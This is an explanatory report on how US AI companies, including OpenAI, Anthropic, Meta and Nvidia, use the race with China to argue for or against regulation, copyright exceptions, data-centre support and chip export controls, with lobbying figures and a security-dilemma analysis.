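# AI companies invoking United States–China rivalry to shape domestic policy

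## The companies, the channels of influence and the idea of a security dilemma

Scale AI prepares data that others use to train AI systems. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, it took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* with the message "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). The advertisement directed readers to a letter in which Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, asked the new administration for five things, including better-directed federal spending on AI.

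Wang was making the race argument, which became common in Washington between 2023 and 2026: the United States must adopt or reject some domestic policy, because otherwise China will win in AI. AI developers, chipmakers and investors all used this argument but drew opposite conclusions from it. Some wanted fewer rules on AI. Others wanted tighter export controls, the legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, so that fewer advanced chips would reach China, while chipmakers wanted to sell more of them there. Still others would accept a slowdown if it bound both countries. Which of these conclusions does the rivalry with China support? And has the argument tied competition between companies to competition between states, so that the United States and China now arm against each other although neither wants to attack?

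### What the companies sell

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop closed models, which customers pay to use over the internet while the companies keep the trained parameters private. All three need enormous computing power, so they want data centres and power plants built quickly. They also compete with Chinese developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on chip sales, so a limit on chip exports costs them little revenue and may hold back a competitor. Anthropic argued for stricter export controls in May 2026, as Axios reported in *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

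Meta earns its money from advertising. It released its Llama models with open weights, meaning that anyone may download and run the trained parameters. A developer cannot cut off a user who misuses a downloaded model, so rules that hold developers responsible for misuse burden open releases more than closed ones.

Nvidia and the smaller AMD make the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, data centres brought in $89.0bn of Nvidia's $96.2bn revenue, according to its *Quarterly Results* (2026). Export controls close part of a very large market to both companies. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told a Washington summit that she accepts controls on the most advanced chips but wants the rest of the world to build on American technology, according to Axios's *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*.

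Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, and Scale AI both sell to the Pentagon, and they stand to sell more if the government believes it is in an arms race. Palantir has won military contracts worth up to $10bn and Scale AI a $249m deal in 2022, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The article's writer also co-wrote a paper critical of the race story, so its choice of examples leans one way, but the contracts and quotations are a matter of record.

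Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm whose profits depend on the growth of the start-ups it invests in. A fixed compliance cost, such as the cost of a mandatory safety report, takes up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not.

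A company's commercial interest in a policy does not make its argument for that policy wrong. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China whether or not those sales help the United States, and Anthropic would gain from a weaker Chinese competitor even if export controls were the wisest policy available. These interests explain why companies that agree about the danger from China ask for such different policies.

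### How a company reaches the government

Registered lobbying is the most visible route. Companies that pay people to lobby federal officials must register them and report each quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (Issue One, 2026) found that six companies (Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Because the filings list subjects but not arguments, they can show that Anthropic's lobbyists discussed export controls with both chambers of Congress and the White House, as *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reported, but not how often those lobbyists mentioned China.

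Testimony before Congress fills part of that gap, since executives there speak on the record. Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. In his later letter to Trump, he put the ratio at about ten to one for the two governments' spending on "implementation and adoption", and he named no source for it. The two figures may well measure different things, but they also show how loosely people in this debate can use numbers about China.

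Companies also make their case in writing. Agencies preparing a policy often publish a request for information, which anyone may answer. The White House issued one in early 2025 for its coming AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its answer and tied all its proposals to the rivalry. Those proposals included faster construction of data centres and looser copyright limits on training data. In its submission, Scale AI asked for firmer enforcement of existing export controls and a greater effort to get allies to adopt American technology.

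Trade associations let competitors speak together and let a company oppose a measure without doing so under its own name. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, opposed stronger export controls. Issue One found that two other associations, TechNet and NetChoice, spent $440,000 and $60,000 respectively on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

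Companies advertise to voters as well as officials. Meta funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The site warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

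Ahead of the 2026 midterms, AI companies, executives and investors also gave more than $180m to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

People also move between the industry and the state. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology officials, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andreessen himself sit on a White House advisory council on AI. The Biden administration had drawn on a different circle. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded two of the research institutes that shaped that administration's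 thinking on chips, and paid for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. (The same foundation, under its new name Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.)

### What they spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5m on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37m since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

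*Who Is Lobbying on AI Regulation, and What They Actually Want*, from the public relations trade site Everything-PR, compiled the filings used for the third-quarter split by company. Its figure for Meta comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The second-quarter sums come from Issue One.

| Company | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
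| Meta | nearly $6m | $5.9m |
| Nvidia | $1.25m | $2.2m |
| Anthropic | $1.97m | $2.1m |
| OpenAI | $1.2m | $1.5m |

Alphabet spent $5.3m on lobbying in the second quarter, and Microsoft about $3m. Everything-PR's third-quarter figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $5.8m, compared with the Project On Government Oversight's $7.5m. The totals probably differ because Everything-PR leaves out the fees of outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports. The second-quarter totals differ by almost exactly the same amount, about $1.7m, which supports this explanation.

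The growth in lobbying spending is more striking than the amounts. OpenAI began lobbying in 2023 and spent $260,000 that year, then $1.7m in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). It spent nearly $3.8m in the first nine months of 2026. Andreessen Horowitz's spending rose from $950,000 in 2023 to $1.7m in 2024. Nvidia spent $4.9m in 2025, about seven times as much as the year before. Yet the $2.2m Nvidia spent in its record quarter for lobbying is only about $23 for every million dollars of its recent quarterly revenue, so a company of that size can find lobbying worth the money even if it expects little from it.

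These totals are a poor measure of how hard each company pushed the race argument, because they cover every subject it raised. Meta's total, for example, includes child safety and privacy, which are unrelated to China.

### The security dilemma

The second question draws on the idea of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm although neither wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that the dilemma arises because states have no higher authority to protect them, so each must gather power for its own safety.

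A security dilemma can arise between two states that want only to be left alone. One builds missiles as a precaution. The other cannot know its neighbour's intentions, which might change under a new government anyway, so it builds missiles too. The first state knows its own missiles were a precaution, so it sees no innocent reason for the response and concludes that it faces an enemy. Both states have then spent money on weapons and are in more danger than before.

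A simple game shows how trust affects the security dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that each state gives 4 points to mutual restraint, 3 to arming alone, 2 to mutual arming and 1 to holding back while the other arms. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above one half. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up in an arms race purely because each thinks the other is too unlikely to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If each state instead prefers arming alone to mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and arming is the better choice whatever the other side does. Reassurance alone can solve a stag hunt, but states in a prisoner's dilemma need some way to reward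 restraint or punish a breach.

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that the severity of such spirals depends on two variables, which combine to give four cases. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence. Jervis measured this partly by whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether offensive and defensive measures can be told apart. A fortress cannot be used to invade a neighbour, but a tank division can be used either to invade or to repel an invasion.

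| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Measures look alike** | The dilemma is at its worst: a state that waits may lose, and every precaution looks like a threat | The dilemma exists, but a state can make itself safe without endangering others much |
| **Measures can be told apart** | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, though an aggressor still has reason to strike | Neither state has much to fear |

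Plain rivalry does not meet this definition. If one side wants to dominate the other, the other side is right to be afraid, and there is no misunderstanding to clear up. Two companies competing for customers do not face a security dilemma either, however much they fear each other. A critic who claims that the United States and China face one in AI has to show that both governments mainly want security and that the measures each takes to get it frighten the other.

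### The race argument in four premises

Whatever policy it serves, the race argument rests on the same four premises:

1. China seeks the same prize as the United States.
2. Coming second would do the United States grave harm.
3. The policy in question changes the lead, meaning the time by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones.
4. The policy costs less than losing would.

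The last premise is looser than it looks. One policy seldom decides a race; at most it shifts the odds. Let Δ*p* be the change that the policy makes in the chance that the United States comes first, *V* the harm of coming second, and *C* the cost of the policy, including any dangers it lets through. The policy is worth having if

Δ*p* × *V* > *C*.

If scrapping a safety rule raises the chance of winning from 60 to 61 per cent, the harm from scrapping it should be compared with one hundredth of the harm of losing. Companies usually state the premise in a way that invites comparison with the whole harm, and much of the argument's force comes from this mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment fund, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". If *V* is that large, almost any positive Δ*p* is enough to justify a policy, so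 people feel little need to measure it. But Δ*p* can also be negative, and then a larger *V* makes the policy worse. Axios called the race with China "an all-purpose card" that supports almost any position. The inequality shows why this works. Policies differ in their effect on the lead, but people are persuaded by the size of the stakes and don't examine that effect.

People in this debate accept different premises, or mean different things by the same ones. Senator Ted Cruz, who wants AI companies to be able to seek relief from regulations, told the summit in Washington that the winner's values will dominate AI. His case depends on the third premise holding for domestic rules, which means the rules must slow American companies enough to matter. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, denied this at the same event. She thought the American effort would falter if businesses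 and consumers did not trust the country's safeguards, which would reverse the sign of Δ*p*.

The dispute over chips goes back to the first premise, about what the prize is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the summit that selling advanced chips to China amounts to "mortgaging our future as a country". That follows if the prize is to be first to very powerful AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual work. Chips are then the means of winning, and selling them to China helps a rival. Krishnan measures success by market share. On that measure the prize is diffusion, the spread of a technology across the world, and each chip sold abroad is a gain for the United States. No estimate of China's chip production could settle this disagreement by itself, because the two men define success differently.

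Supporters of a slowdown that binds both countries can accept the first three premises and still object to racing. They include the danger of the technology itself in *C*, and seek a policy that reduces this danger without changing the lead. By autumn 2026 the slowdown had moved to the centre of American technology policy, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Some critics reject the first premise. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI. If China is pursuing something other than AGI, neither American rules nor American chip exports can make the United States lose a race to AGI, though China might still harm it in other ways.

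### Chronology

- **October 2022:** The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, the California bill on safety tests.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI on the day that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
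- **23 July 2025:** Trump presents his AI Action Plan and signs an order at a summit called "Winning the AI Race"; Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, judges that safety was left behind.
- **August 2025:** Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launch the super PAC Leading the Future.
- **Early December 2025:** Lawmakers keep the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, out of the defence bill, in what Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) presents as a victory for Nvidia.
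- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order to limit state regulation of AI, after Congress twice declined to pass preemption, a federal rule that prevents the states from making or enforcing their own.
- **May 2026:** During Trump's summit in China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announces that the two countries will set up a protocol on AI safety.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models.
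- **29 September 2026:** Leading AI executives sign an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

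## The case that regulation would hand China the lead

The claim that American rules help China is older than ChatGPT. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition in the United States would make American companies fall behind Chinese competitors that worked under different rules. Five years later Marc Andreessen applied the same reasoning to AI as a whole, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have since made versions of the argument to Congress and the White House.

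### Andreessen's essay

Andreessen made the case most plainly in a June 2023 essay. He dismissed the danger from the technology itself, arguing that AI is a machine without goals and is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill its owner (as summarized by Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). The danger he took seriously was that China's leaders see AI as a means of controlling their population and intend to spread that use of it around the world. He concluded that the United States should pursue technological superiority and not let unfounded panics hold AI back.

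In the inequality Δ*p* × *V* > *C*, Andreessen treated *V*, the harm of losing, as very high and *C*, the harm of going without safety rules, as close to zero. Someone who shares his fear of China but thinks advanced AI could escape human control has to weigh the two dangers against each other, and the essay is little help with that.

A month later Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could have two very different conversations in Washington with the "exact same person" (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). He said officials wanted to damage American technology companies when those companies were the subject, but wanted them to succeed when the subject was China's plans for AI.

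Andreessen thinks the second conversation matters more, and he was worried about AI security cameras. Chinese companies are among the world leaders in making them, and can sell them to governments whose 5G networks already run on Chinese equipment. But someone could agree that the spread of these cameras should be stopped and still have no view on whether to stop an American law on safety tests.

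### How Altman came to the argument

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, initially supported some regulation, telling a Senate committee in May 2023 that he favored independent licensing for certain AI models (Tech Brew, 2025).

Between the two hearings, Altman (2024) published *Who will control the future of AI?* in *The Washington Post*. He described a choice between a global AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, and wrote, "There is no third option". He thought the United States was ahead but that its lead was "far from guaranteed", and he cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

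Altman then asked for four things, listed in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024): better security around the technology, many more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on export controls and foreign investment, and new international arrangements for setting norms. One of his models for these arrangements was ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. The list did not include lighter regulation, and his request for better security began with the industry's own duties. Lockwood, in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, quotes him as saying that American AI companies "need to craft robust security measures".

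A Senate hearing in May 2025 was titled "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said that an American-led AI built on democratic values must prevail over an authoritarian one. He never named China in it, and he mostly asked for construction, writing that "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it."

During the senators' questions, Altman told Ted Cruz that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". Cruz then asked how much a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's would harm the American effort. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). He said that an AI developer needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that rules which hold back any of the three will drive customers to a better product from somewhere else.

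Altman's position was less sweeping than that word suggests. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, objected that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not, and that some policy was good but could easily go too far. He also agreed with Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk. But when Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards, the other three witnesses said yes and Altman said, "I don't think we need it."

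The examples at the hearing were weaker than the conclusions. Cruz cited SB 1047, the California bill, as a model registry that had been "overwhelmingly defeated". The legislature had passed it before the governor vetoed it, and it called for tests, not permits. Altman said OpenAI often launches new features later in the European Union because of the procedures there. That is good evidence that approval procedures delay sales where they apply, but much weaker evidence that they delay the research behind the next model.

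The witnesses' arguments were stronger together, though, than any one was alone. The American lead is short, and American rules bind American companies while Chinese companies carry on. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz made the second point to Semafor by imagining China's developers saying, "we sure as hell aren't slowing ourselves down". Whoever wins a foreign market first may also keep it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that 78 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and that Huawei's early start in 5G had proved hard to reverse. If all this is right, a delay of a few months, trivial in most industries, could have lasting effects.

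The argument that regulation would hand China the lead is a serious objection to a rule that delays every release. It is a much weaker objection to a requirement to publish a safety report, which need not delay any release. People who make the argument seldom distinguish between the two kinds of rule.

### What OpenAI asked of the White House

OpenAI set out its requests most fully in March 2025, when the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan. The White House (2025) counted more than 10,000 public comments. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's 15-page comment.

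The words "China", "Chinese", "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) occur 36 times in it. They are spread very unevenly:

| Part of the submission | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Introduction and summary | 19 |
| Preemption | 1 |
| Export policy | 10 |
| Copyright | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 2 |
| Government adoption | 0 |

More than half of the mentions come before the first detailed proposal. The rivalry frames the whole document, but only some of the requests depend on it.

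OpenAI wanted the federal government to preempt state AI laws, and counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. Its proposal would have replaced binding duties with voluntary ones. Companies could choose to share information about their models and risks with a federal office, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute. In return, they would get an easier route to federal contracts and protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, for which OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example.

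The request discusses China almost entirely in its summary, where Lehane wrote that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws burden only one side. The chapter on preemption mentions China once, as an example of a country that spies on companies. Lehane is right that enforcement is uneven, since a state can do little to a developer in Hangzhou whose model anyone can download. But the same is true of American tax and labour law, so uneven enforcement alone cannot determine which laws the country should give up.

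Federal agencies may use a cloud service only after a security review, which Lehane says takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for a commercial review. To speed up government adoption of AI, OpenAI asked for a faster path to approval, quicker purchasing and security clearances, and federal money for custom models trained on classified data. China appears only in the summary, as a country with ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and military.

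OpenAI would gain a very large customer. One of its suggested criteria for the faster path was that the supplier's own model rank in the top 20 of a recognised evaluation, which OpenAI would easily meet and most small suppliers would not. The request still has merit, because if a review takes a year longer than it needs to, the government should shorten it whatever China does.

On export policy, OpenAI asked the government to loosen some rules and add others. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers, with different limits on access to advanced American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one and remove the caps on how much computing power those countries could buy. China would stay in the bottom tier, under strict controls. OpenAI also wanted the United States to coordinate global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's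 chips.

Lehane described the market at stake as the whole world except China and its few allies. In that market, OpenAI would gain customers and no longer face Chinese competitors. Two months later Altman told the Senate about OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which the company helps governments build data centres and the governments invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The race argument can consistently support both a ban on a rival's equipment and an exemption from state law, because both favour American companies, but it is not a general case for free markets.

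### Copyright

The copyright request is where OpenAI leaned hardest on China. Its reasoning, with Altman's testimony filling in the first step, goes like this:

1. A leading model needs computing power, algorithms and data, and a developer that is short of any one of them falls behind.
2. Chinese developers will train on whatever they can get, including copyrighted work, because Beijing supports them and is unlikely to respect foreign copyright.
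3. American developers can match this only if training counts as fair use, the doctrine in American law that permits some copying without the owner's permission.
4. If it does not count, Chinese developers will have more data and will build better models.
5. The government should therefore protect the freedom to train on copyrighted work.

If the fourth step happens, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He added that a stricter law would do little for writers and artists, because Chinese developers probably already have their work.

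The argument is weakest between the third step and the fourth. A developer without fair use can still train on books and newspapers if it buys licences. It loses the money it spends on them, and access to works whose owners refuse to sell or cannot be found. The loss of access is the best point in OpenAI's favour, because nobody can negotiate with the author of every web page. But the price of licences alone is unlikely to make a developer lose a race. Seven months later OpenAI (2025) told the White House that Stargate's first six sites would bring over $400bn of investment in three years, and a company that can finance this can pay to license many books.

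*The New York Times* was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, as Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted in a disclosure. Lehane proposed, among other steps, that the government monitor "ongoing litigation" and weigh in where innovation was at risk. That could mean the government taking OpenAI's side in court.

In May 2025, Schatz put the creators' reply to the witnesses. He said that what the industry calls data is human creativity, and that "we got to pay people for their knowledge". He feared that models would stall if developers did not. If American models need new writing and research to stay ahead, then competition with China is a reason to pay for that work. More than 400 actors, directors and musicians had made a related case in an open letter to the White House that March, defending the creative industries as an American strength in their own right. Smith replied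 to Schatz that copyright protects the words of a book but not its ideas, so a reader who remembers the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* owes nothing.

Not all creators and scholars oppose the companies. The Authors Alliance (2025), a writers' group, told the White House that there is a strong argument for treating AI training as fair use, and that legislation saying so would avoid drawn-out lawsuits. It cited earlier decisions that let search engines copy whole works. Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, also asked for broad copyright exceptions in the name of American leadership. He and Peter Yu, a fellow law professor, had compared copyright law across the world and found a rough equilibrium on AI training, though not a full consensus.

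The legal case for fair use may well be right, but it does not depend on competition with China. What DeepSeek does in China does not help a judge decide whether training harms the market for a novel. Competition with China matters only if the legal case fails and the companies ask Congress to change the law, and they should then give Congress an estimate of what licences would cost.

### Data centres and energy

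The energy argument has fewer weak steps. Better models need more computing power, which needs more electricity, and China can build power stations quickly while American projects wait for permits. Lehane told Fox Business that the United States was ahead in talent and chips, but that China's authoritarian system had let it make rapid progress on energy (*OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said much the same when Trump presented the finished AI Action Plan, describing a Chinese government "removing obstacles" and building huge amounts of power for data centres (Fox Business, *America 'going to win' AI race against China*).

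Smith gave the Senate the most useful evidence, testifying that Microsoft usually gets its local and state permits in six to nine months, but that a single federal permit for building on wetlands takes 18 to 24 months. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, told the same committee that "every month of delay represents lost ground" and that failure to add power could cede ground to China in particular. Its statement, in *Senate Hearing 119-143*, also contains figures that make the American position look less desperate. The United States had about 40 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity and six of the ten largest markets. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy expected that share to reach between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028.

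Besides quicker permits, OpenAI wanted tax credits, loans and guaranteed government purchases of computing power. It also suggested a national security waiver from environmental review, and using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to give data centres priority for turbines and transformers. Lehane warned that if the United States did not move fast, investors' money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party.

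OpenAI stood to gain more from these requests than from any of the others, because it was planning the data centres. Investors in Stargate would collect the profits, while other people would bear part of the cost. Lehane acknowledged this when he wrote that new power lines are held up until there is agreement about which customers will pay higher bills. A taxpayer guarantee is harder to justify than a faster wetlands permit, but the argument about China is the same for both.

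Those bills are one reason Americans have opposed data centres near their homes, and in 2026 some of the industry's allies began to blame China for the opposition. Doug Kelly runs the American Edge Project, the advocacy group that Meta funds. Transformer reported that he claimed Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated push against American data centres and that lawmakers such as Senator Bernie Sanders were "walking right into it". Sanders had just appeared on a panel about AI risk with two Chinese scientists. Kelly argued elsewhere that Beijing "is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves" because it cannot build faster than America.

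The claim has some basis. Kelly relied on an article in the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative news site, about Chinese state media reports on data centres and rising energy costs in the United States. But experts quoted in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) said it was far-fetched to think China was driving the opposition in any meaningful way. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, said that state media tends to pick up existing American disputes and was probably "riding that wave".

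Supporting Kelly's claim would require evidence that the coverage reached people in the affected towns and changed their minds. An article about what Chinese media published cannot provide that evidence. People who live beside a planned data centre also have more immediate concerns, such as their electricity bills.

People outside the industry also argue for building data centres, and one can agree with them without taking the propaganda story seriously. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, told Congress that Chinese models lag behind American ones but that China is running "several different AI races" at once. He recommended help for data-centre construction, along with export controls and support for open models.

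### Where the other companies agreed

Google's submission made most of the same domestic requests as OpenAI's, but in a cooler tone. It spoke of a "global AI competition" and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* reports that the company called energy policy the "core constraint" on new infrastructure, warned against a patchwork of state rules and asked for balanced export controls. Google also made the same request as OpenAI on copyright, arguing that copyright, privacy and patent policies "can impede appropriate access to data", as quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

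Google has not opposed all regulation, however. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests a regulator for frontier AI that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. The paper compares this to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers. Such a regulator would go much further than OpenAI's voluntary partnership, though companies that pay for their regulator may expect some say in how it behaves.

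Meta used DeepSeek's success to argue for American open models and asked for an executive order on fair use, Platformer reported. Support for open models would benefit Meta, which gives its own away. Zuckerberg made the argument again in August 2026, when Meta released a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop. In a 6,500-word essay, he presented them as a challenge to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot and asked Washington to support American efforts, according to Fortune (2026).

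Anthropic also answered the White House's request, according to Just Security. Like OpenAI and Google, it wanted more energy for AI and faster adoption by government. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. But it also wanted the government to test powerful models for threats to national security. By July 2026 Dario Amodei was calling for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities cheaply. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compared his statement with one Zuckerberg made the next day and described Altman as trying to take both sides.

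Anthropic's Amodei saw Chinese open models as a reason for controls, while Meta's Zuckerberg saw the same models as a reason to release more American open models. The companies share a wish for power stations and government customers, but they disagree on safety rules, and their positions follow their business models fairly closely. It is therefore too broad to say that "the industry" believes regulation would hand China the lead, even though three of its largest companies have argued something like it.

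### The campaigns

Voters hear a much shorter version of the same argument. In 2025 the American Edge Project ran advertisements telling viewers to "protect America's competitive edge", and Kelly warned that a rush into uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", as Transformer reported. Kelly's one-sentence version leaves out the point about enforcement that made the connection between state laws and Chinese progress plausible in Lehane's version, which took several pages.

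The super PAC Leading the Future has raised more than $140m. Its stated aims include opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In 2026 Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave it $50m, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $25m. The PAC works through one committee for Republican primaries and another for Democratic ones. By 26 October 2026 it had spent $27.4m on primaries and $7.4m on general elections.

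Almost a quarter of that spending, $8.2m, went on opposing Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress. As a member of the state assembly, he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. The most the group spent supporting any candidate was $1.4m, for Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. It seems most likely to have spent so much on a single seat to show other legislators that sponsoring a safety bill could lose them an election, since defeating Bores could not undo the RAISE Act.

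Build American AI, the group's non-profit arm, does not have to name its donors. In May 2026 *Wired* revealed that it was paying social media influencers to make videos that presented Chinese AI as a threat. Capelouto counts this among several signs that China had become an "all-purpose bogeyman" in American debates about technology. Viewers may not realise that anyone paid for such videos, whereas they can find out who paid for a super PAC's advertisement.

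The following month The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, connected Build American AI to a set of fake accounts. One of them, "JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI while posting pro-China opinions and memes that encouraged violence against AI development. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. The fake account went further than Andreessen, who had argued that safety rules would help China whatever their supporters intended, by portraying a supporter who wanted China to win.

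## The dispute over chips: Anthropic for denial, Nvidia for sale

Anthropic and Nvidia both tell Washington that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. Anthropic argues that the government should therefore keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia argues that it should let China buy them. Money explains part of the disagreement, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic needs them. But each side also has a theory of how one country gets ahead of another, and there is more evidence about those theories than about most of companies' arguments against state laws.

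### A lead that buys time

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do, Amodei described the "entente strategy" behind Anthropic's position. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build bigger models quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the adversaries would become isolated, until they would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

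Amodei offered this as a guess, and it depends on China's leaders watching a hostile coalition pull ahead and deciding not to resist, which is a lot to expect. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, rejected the idea in *The AGI Entente Delusion* as "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the coalition would be racing towards something that could defeat its own members as easily as its enemies.

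Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued for a long lead in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness*. His example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq 20,000 or more. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to compress decades of military research into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. The Gulf War shows that armies with much better weapons win, but the claim that AI can produce such weapons in a year or two is a forecast.

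Both men want the lead for safety as well. Aschenbrenner argued that a country two years ahead could pause for six months at a dangerous moment to test its systems, while a country two months ahead would not dare to. Amodei gave the newsletter ChinaTalk nearly the same example, a two-year lead with six months of it spent on making models safe. He admitted that staying ahead of China was "in tension" with developing AI carefully, but he thought export controls eased the tension by slowing China down.

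The United States does not have that margin. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, put the US lead over China at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Six months of safety work would reduce that lead to between zero and three months.

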